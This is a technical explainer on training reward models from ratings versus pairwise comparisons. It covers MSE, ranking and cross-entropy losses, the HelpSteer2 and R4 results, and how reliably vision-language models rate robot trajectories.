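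Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents. This is unsurprising, because they supply rewards for single steps directly, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps. The researchers acknowledge that such descriptions would be difficult to collect from people. They also report that other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which they think challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior. This is a weaker claim than that ratings are better, and the results varied by environment.

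With fewer labels, agents trained on comparisons still performed relatively well, while those trained on ratings became noticeably worse. Metz and colleagues warn that this test may be unfair to ratings, because they set the ten rating classes using the full set of 10,000 segments and didn't set new ones for the smaller sample.

They also added noise to the feedback. For ratings, they drew a new value from a bell curve centred on the original rating and cut off at 1 and 10. For comparisons, they added noise to each segment's return and chose the segment with the higher result, so the choice flipped most often when the returns were close. As the noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons departed further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. The agents' performance fell less than one might expect, and some agents even improved. In general, how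 closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed.

How well the result applies to people depends on the size of this noise. At the lowest level, a rating from the middle of the scale typically moves by about one point, roughly as much as the button study implies for real teachers. At the middle level (0.5 in the paper's notation), it moves by about 2.5 points. Because of the cut-off, errors near the ends of the scale don't average zero. At the middle level, a true 10 becomes a 6.6 on average and a true 1 becomes a 4.4. Averaging many such ratings would recover the right order but strongly compress the scale.

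### Why simulated ratings flatter the MSE loss

Simulated ratings usually have equal gaps between levels and follow a standard that never changes. They are also based on a sum of true step rewards, sometimes discounted, with no extra weight for the most intense moment or the last one. These properties suit the MSE loss, but there is reason to doubt that human ratings have any of them.

Simulated comparisons are also idealised, since they use the same sums, but the comparison loss requires less of the teacher. A teacher might compress the upper half of the scale, so that true values of 6, 8 and 10 become ratings of 6, 7 and 7.5, or might rate everything two points lower after lunch. Either error changes the ratings but not the comparisons. Leaving such errors out of a simulation therefore helps the MSE loss more than the comparison loss.

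Simulations can also leave out an advantage of comparisons. Human comparisons are more reliable partly because the teacher judges both segments in the same mood, and a program that disturbs the two returns independently, as in the noise test, omits this effect. A more realistic simulation would pass the returns through an uneven scale, let the teacher's standard drift, give both segments in a pair some of the same error, and measure the effort of each answer in seconds. Until researchers choose those settings from human data, a simulation in which ratings outperform comparisons mainly shows that MSE works when its assumptions are true.

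### When the trajectory is a written response

Developers of language models also choose between ratings and comparisons. For a language model, the trajectory is a written response to a prompt, and each action is a word or part of a word. The reward model usually takes the whole response as input and predicts a single number, so it does not have to divide a rating among steps and can fit judgements that are not sums of rewards for each step. Training it on ratings with a squared error loss is ordinary regression.

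In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same responses agree. Annotators rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs of responses, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The preference implied by a pair's ratings differed from the direct judgment in 58% of 500 human comparisons. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of feedback on a larger set, and they disagreed 59.4% of the time.

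Ties may explain much of the 58% disagreement rate, which is close to the 67% expected if both answers were random choices among the three options. A pair also counts as a disagreement if the two ratings are equal and the annotator prefers one response when asked to choose. Such cases must be common, because about 80% of the responses were rated above 4 and many received the maximum of 7. If the ratings were equal for 40% of the pairs and the annotators nearly always chose a winner, ties alone would account for most of the 58%. Annotators also disagree when they use the same format. A fourth person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit for cases where only one side called the pair equal.

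Coarse scales and carelessness explain only part of the inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues found that responses with contradictory feedback tended to be close in quality, and they traced some contradictions to a change in what annotators valued. In one case, annotators rated the more informative response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both. Placing two responses side by side may reveal an error that a reader of one response would miss. Ratings and comparisons then measure somewhat different things, so collecting more labels would not make them agree.

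This also makes it hard to say which format trains the better reward model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and another on comparisons. They used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. Each reward model then selected the best of several responses by the same language model. When people judged the selected responses by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate over the unselected responses by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. The gap in the second test is small, but the comparison-trained model's advantage in the first clearly depends on the format of the test.

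Comparisons also cost more to collect than ratings. Five responses to a prompt need only five ratings, but they form ten pairs to compare. The researchers paid about 150 dollars for 24,600 machine ratings and 600 dollars for 46,500 machine comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because the researchers showed each pair to the model in both orders. The number of pairs grows just as quickly for people if they have to compare them all.

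### A matched test with human labels

Researchers at Nvidia collected HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of language model responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression model trained on these ratings is a language model with an added final layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. The loss is the squared error between these numbers and the human ratings. To get a single reward, the developer can take a weighted sum of the five numbers or use the one for helpfulness alone.

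*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added human comparisons of the same responses, which let the researchers test both losses on matched data. For each pair, three to five annotators chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could mark both responses invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and discarded 10% of the pairs because even these answers were too far apart. They also discarded the 22% of the sample for which the average rounded to zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

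Because the comparisons include a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, the researchers tried three versions of the comparison loss. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other:

- The plain loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ and ignores the strength.
- The margin loss is $\log(1+e^{-(\Delta-m)})$, which requires a larger difference for a stronger preference.
- The scaled loss is $m\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the data.

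If one response is much better ($m=3$) and the model predicts a difference of 2, the plain loss is 0.13, the margin loss 1.31 and the scaled loss 0.38.

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it gives the better response the higher score, and the overall result is the average accuracy over four categories.

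| Training | Overall accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Plain comparison loss | 91.5% |
| Comparison loss with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled comparison loss | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled comparison loss | 93.7% |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons were 0.3 points apart, a difference that chance alone can produce with about 3,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Regression's 1.5-point lead over the plain comparison loss is harder to attribute to chance. Regression led by about four points both on safety and on difficult conversations, but trailed by about two on reasoning.

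This is fairly strong evidence that squared error can work with real human ratings. RewardBench even tests reward models on comparisons, which should favour models trained on comparisons if test format matters here as it did for Bansal and colleagues. But the datasets were matched by prompt and response, not by how long the annotators took. The annotators had also rated both responses before comparing them, so the experiment does not show how good or how quick comparisons would have been without the ratings.

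Rating first may also explain why the two formats agreed much better here than in the earlier study. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though averaging over several annotators and removing outliers also contributed to this. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues report that comparisons derived from the ratings were less useful for training than direct comparisons.

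Training on ratings first and then on comparisons produced the best result in the table. The regression model had learned a rough scale of helpfulness, and the comparisons refined the order of responses that were close together. Starting from the regression model also raised the score with the plain comparison loss from 91.5% to 92.7%. After a further adjustment to its weights, the combined model reached 94.1%, the highest score on the public RewardBench ranking on 1 October 2024.

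Combining ratings with comparisons has a drawback, because training on comparisons makes the scores lose their absolute meaning. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful at all. The final combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and only had meaning relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can use the regression model to discard every response below a fixed standard, but a model trained on comparisons can only be used to keep the best response to each prompt, even if all of them are bad.

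## Losses that rely on the order of ratings

When a teacher sorts trajectories into bad, neutral and good, the labels have an order but no defined distances between them. To train on them with MSE, a researcher has to turn them into numbers, and choosing 0, 1 and 2 assumes that neutral lies halfway between bad and good. In several newer methods, the teacher still rates one trajectory at a time, but the reward model only has to put the trajectories into the right class or order.

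### Fitting classes instead of numbers

White and colleagues number the rating classes from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best. Their program first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest among the rated trajectories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde G(\sigma)=\frac{\hat G(\sigma)-\min\hat G}{\max\hat G-\min\hat G}$$

It then divides this range with boundaries $0=B_0\le B_1\le\dots\le B_n=1$, so that the number of predicted returns in each class equals the number of times the teacher chose that class. Suppose a teacher rates five attempts bad, three neutral and two good, and the rescaled returns are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. The first boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 0.35, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.70. A stricter teacher's ratings would give different boundaries for the same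 returns, and the classes need not be equally wide.

The boundaries only match the counts. To get the right attempts into each class, the program converts a return into a probability for every class $i$:

$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde G(\sigma)-B_i)(\tilde G(\sigma)-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde G(\sigma)-B_j)(\tilde G(\sigma)-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative when the return is between the two boundaries of a class and positive when it is outside them, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ represents how reliable the labels are. With $k=30$, an attempt with a return of 0.50 has a 94% probability of being neutral, 4% of being bad and 2% of being good. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the teacher's label. For this attempt, it is 0.06 if the teacher said neutral and 3.2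 if the teacher said bad.

This cross-entropy loss takes the order of the ratings into account because all the class probabilities come from a single return. If the teacher called an attempt bad, the loss is 3.2 for a predicted return of 0.50, in the neutral range, and 15.5 for a return of 0.90, in the good range. Wu and colleagues object that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 counts the same as mistaking it for a 1. Their objection holds for cross-entropy in general but not for this loss.

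The loss does not preserve differences between attempts in the same class. White and colleagues say that the probability of a class is highest when the return is in the middle of its range. This is roughly right for the neutral class, so training pulls all neutral attempts towards the same return, even if the teacher liked some of them better. For the two outer classes, however, the probability peaks at the ends of the scale. The probability of "bad" is 97.5% in the middle of its range and 99.9% at a return of 0. Training therefore pushes bad attempts towards 0 and good ones towards 1, although the labels don't justify this either.

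In the user study by White and colleagues, participants spent equal time on ratings and comparisons, so they could give more ratings if ratings were faster to give. On two simulated robots, with seven participants each, agents trained on ratings with only two classes did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. One participant's ratings for the running robot led to a final reward below −10, while most runs ended above 20. The researchers also plotted the three best participants separately, and ratings did better on both robots, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results. Six other participants taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and both formats worked. The researchers preferred the best backflip learned from ratings, but they judged the videos themselves.

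White and colleagues expect their reward model to be less refined than one trained on comparisons because it does not separate trajectories in the same class. They suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later. The best reward model in the HelpSteer2 experiment was trained in the same order.

### Ranking one trajectory from each class

Kharyal and colleagues do without boundaries in their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4). Each training step has four parts:

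1. The program draws one trajectory at random from each rating class.
2. The reward model predicts their returns.
3. The program ranks these returns from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.
4. The loss is the average squared gap between each trajectory's rank $\hat R(\sigma_i)$ and its class $c_i$:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\hat R(\sigma_i)-c_i\bigr)^2$$

In the paper's example, three trajectories have classes 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns have ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

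$$\tfrac13\bigl[(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2\bigr]=\tfrac23$$

The model ranks the best trajectory correctly but swaps the other two. If it had instead swapped the best and the worst, the loss would be 8/3, so larger mistakes in the order lead to a larger loss.

Gradient descent can't learn from ordinary ranks, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank unchanged, and when a rank does change, it jumps. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually when returns are close. With two trajectories and a smoothing strength of 1, a gap of 0.4 between the returns gives soft ranks of 0.3 and 0.7. Once the gap reaches 1, the ranks are exactly 0 and 1, and the loss stops pushing the returns apart. The program averages the loss over 64 draws before each update, because a single draw gives an unreliable gradient.

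This loss lets the model give different returns to trajectories in the same class. It also lets the teacher add a new class or merge two old ones during training. Drawing from every class keeps common labels from outweighing rare ones, but it makes errors in rare labels more harmful. If a teacher calls 60 attempts bad and only one good, the good attempt appears in every draw and each bad one in only a sixtieth of them. If the teacher chose that one label by mistake, the error would affect every update. Some participants in the user study of Kharyal and colleagues did use a class only once.

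### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the ranking loss has exactly the right set of solutions under three assumptions:

- The teacher has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories by return into classes without ever making an error.
- The reward model is able to represent the teacher's reward function.
- The ranking operator produces exact ranks.

A reward function then minimises the loss if and only if it agrees with all the labels, meaning that it gives every trajectory a higher return than all trajectories in lower classes. The teacher's reward function may not minimise the cross-entropy loss, however, because that loss is lowest when returns lie at a particular position within each class, and the teacher's returns may lie elsewhere.

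The third assumption can be relaxed. The result still holds if each soft rank is off by less than $(\sqrt{2n}-2)/(n-2)$ and every loss up to the square of the largest rank error counts as a solution. The limit on the rank error is 0.45 for three classes and 0.29 for twelve.

The first assumption is much less realistic. In the button study, people seldom gave the same clip the same number twice. Kharyal and colleagues show that with noisy labels, the expected loss is lowest when a trajectory's rank equals its average class, for the same reason that MSE fits the average rating. The model can therefore still learn the right order if better trajectories get higher labels on average. However, the derivation does not account for a mislabelled trajectory also being drawn as the representative of the wrong class. The result also offers no protection when a teacher becomes stricter as the agent improves.

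R4 was tested on a pendulum task with a share of the simulated labels moved up or down by one class with equal probability. With 80% of the labels moved, R4 did about as well as the cross-entropy loss with 10% moved. This kind of noise is a favourable case because the errors largely cancel in the average, so the result is little evidence of how R4 handles drift or bias.

### The compressed scale again

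Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the order of values, not the distances between them. In the earlier example of a compressed scale, clips with no useful step, one $a$ step and one $b$ step had true values of 0, 1 and 3 but ratings of 0, 2 and 4. Training with MSE therefore made $b$ worth twice as much as $a$, and the agent wrongly preferred five $a$ steps to two $b$ steps.

The ranking loss treats the three ratings as classes 0, 1 and 2. With exact ranks, it is zero for all rewards with $0<a<b$. The true rewards are now among the solutions, but so are $a=1$ and $b=1.1$. The agent makes the right choice only if $b$ is more than 2.5 times $a$, and the labels contain no evidence of whether it is.

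In practice, the smoothing determines which rewards the model learns. If the model stores one reward for each kind of step and starts from zero, gradient descent with a smoothing strength of 1 leads to $a=1$ and $b=2$, because these rewards put the three returns exactly one point apart. Training can therefore produce equal gaps even though the ranking loss doesn't require them. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ is the same as with MSE, and the agent makes the same mistake.

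Rating more varied trajectories helps. If the teacher also rates the two longer attempts, and rates two $b$ steps above five $a$ steps, the order of all five trajectories requires $b$ to be between 2.5 and 5 times $a$, so every solution leads to the right choice between these two attempts. Order alone can therefore give some information about distances if the rated trajectories include the trade-off that matters.

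Ignoring the distances between ratings matters more when a policy's outcomes vary by chance. Suppose one policy always produces middling attempts, and another produces excellent and worthless ones equally often. The order of the three outcomes doesn't determine which policy is better on average. With an MSE loss, the comparison at least depends on the teacher's numbers, though these may be distorted.

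### Learning results with the ranking loss

Kharyal and colleagues compared the two losses on stored trajectories, using the same labels for both. They ran each simulated condition five times. The human ratings came from seven participants for the reaching arm and six for the hopping robot. The table gives the average final return of the trained agents, where higher is better.

| Task | Source of ratings | Ranking loss | Cross-entropy loss |
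|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Program | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Double pendulum | Program | 9,212 | 8,486 |
| Running robot | Program | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| Reaching arm | People | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping robot | People | 1,410 | 724 |

With simulated ratings, the difference in final return was significant only for the reaching arm, but agents for the other two tasks learned significantly faster with the ranking loss. With human ratings, the ranking loss significantly improved both final return and learning speed in both tasks. The human results are the best evidence for the method because participants used very different numbers of classes and used some of them rarely. But the study tested the ranking loss only against another way of learning from classes. It did not ask participants to compare trajectories, and no condition fitted the raw ratings by MSE.

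A larger experiment included three methods that learn from comparisons. A simulated teacher judged new segments while the agent trained on one of six tasks. R4 had the highest average final return on five of them. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, it reached 537, while no other method exceeded 31. The budget allowed as many ratings as comparisons, even though a comparison requires watching two segments.

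The paper's statistical claims for this experiment are too strong. On one walking task, R4 finished at 737 and the best comparison method at 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, but five runs per method with these spreads would give about 0.4. The test probably treated several episodes from the same run as independent. The p-values in the paper's tables meet its stated threshold for R4 learning faster than all four comparison methods on only one task, the standing humanoid, but the paper claims this result for three.

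The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own rule for selecting segments, and its simulated teacher used extra classes to distinguish poor attempts early on. The researchers tried the feedback schedule with the other methods, but it didn't help them.

### Adding distances back

The combined loss of Wu and colleagues includes a squared error, which needs a number for each class. They compute this number as

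$$y=\log\Bigl(1+\alpha\sum_t c\Bigr)$$

where $c$ is the class and the sum runs over the steps of the segment. With their value of $\alpha=0.5$ and 50 steps, classes 0 to 3 become 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The step from class 0 to class 1 is almost five times as large as the step from 1 to 2. The researchers chose the logarithm to keep training stable when most early ratings are low, and not because they had measured how teachers space their ratings. The method therefore gives up much of the freedom that ordered classes provide. It replaces the assumption of equal gaps with another fixed set of gaps.

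In their simulations, the agents trained with a suitable number of classes even outperformed agents trained on the true reward. The suitable number was between two and six, but the researchers identified it by measuring the agents' true returns, which are not available to someone who needs a learned reward model.

### Ratings from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can replace the human teacher. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro first describe a robot's progress on its task and then choose a class such as bad, average or good. For three simulated tasks with a robot arm, the researchers gave the model only single images with the arm removed, so its ratings can reflect whether a drawer is open,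 but not whether the robot opened it roughly.

The cross-entropy loss of White and colleagues was unstable with these labels. Early in training, almost all labels were "bad", so a batch could contain a single class and no evidence about where that class's boundary should lie. The reward model then tended to predict that class for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore included examples from every class in each batch and gave rare classes more weight. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because each one has a winner and a loser.

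The other reason was wrong labels. Luu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted class probabilities and the label. If the labelled class has probability $Q$, this sum is

$$(1-Q)+(1-Q)=2(1-Q)$$

The new loss can never exceed 2, whereas the cross-entropy grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. The attempt labelled bad despite a predicted return of 0.90 contributes 15.5 to the cross-entropy but only 2 to the new loss. The gradient of the new loss also nearly vanishes there, so training mostly ignores labels to which the reward model assigns very low probability. This protects against mistaken labels, but training could also ignore a correct label that contradicts an early mistake by the reward model.

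The method did best in six of seven groups of simulated tasks, with three runs each, and changing the loss contributed most to the improvement. One competing method used the same number of comparisons from the same model. On a real robot, agents opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for agents whose only reward came at the end of a successful demonstration. The process still needed people, who recorded 50 demonstrations per task by remote control for the robot to learn from.

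The vision-language model's accuracy varied by task. Luu and colleagues had it rate successful recordings ten times and checked the "bad" and "good" labels against the true state of the task. It was right 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, but only 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for kicking a ball into a goal. They consider the inconsistencies minor because accuracy varied little between the ten rounds. But about a third of the labels for the drawer and ball tasks were wrong in each round, and averaging repeated ratings cannot remove an error that the model makes every time.

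More recent models also make serious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5. The average error was 0.81 points for GPT-5 and 0.67 for a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this. When the task was to open a drawer, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a robot that left it closed and a 2 to one that opened it.

The score can even depend on how the task is worded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept 2,390 recordings of real robots fixed and rephrased the goals without changing their meaning. They counted how often a recording received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) under different wordings:

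| Model | Contradictions with synonyms | Contradictions when an action became a goal state or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |

These rates count a recording if any two of its wordings produce conflicting verdicts, so a single rewording changes the verdict less often, in about 10% of cases for GPT-5.1 with the larger changes. Jeung and colleagues found that neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the problem, though newer models may do better. The specialised model may have an advantage partly because the recordings came from the benchmark published with it.

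A loss that uses only the order of ratings cannot correct such errors, because a failed trajectory rated 5 has the wrong rank as well as the wrong distance from other trajectories. The errors would not show up as noise in training either, because the wording normally stays the same there. A researcher could ask for each rating under several wordings and discard or recheck the trajectories whose ratings conflict.

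### How many classes to use

With few classes, many trajectories share a label, so the labels can't be used to tell which of them is better. If the teacher uses all classes equally often, two randomly chosen trajectories share a class half the time with two classes, a fifth of the time with five and a tenth with ten. Unbalanced labels increase this share. If one of three classes contains 80% of the trajectories and the other two contain 10% each, 66% of pairs share a class.

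More classes reduce the ties but don't always improve learning. In the small one-teacher test by White and colleagues, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. In their simulations, more classes helped a walking robot, but two or three worked better than larger numbers for a four-legged robot, even though the ratings came from a program, which applies six classes as consistently as two. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced class boundaries didn't suit the returns that the four-legged robot achieved.

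The vision-language model did worse with four classes than with two or three. Two classes were best for the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three were best for the drawer, which can be partly open. But R4 performed similarly on the reaching task with different numbers of simulated classes.

Three to seven classes is therefore a reasonable starting point but not an established optimum. When in doubt, it is safer to start with slightly more classes than seem necessary, as long as the teacher can say what each one means, because a researcher can merge neighbouring classes after collecting the ratings. This is useful when, for example, one class contains a single trajectory. Splitting a class requires the teacher to watch the recordings again.
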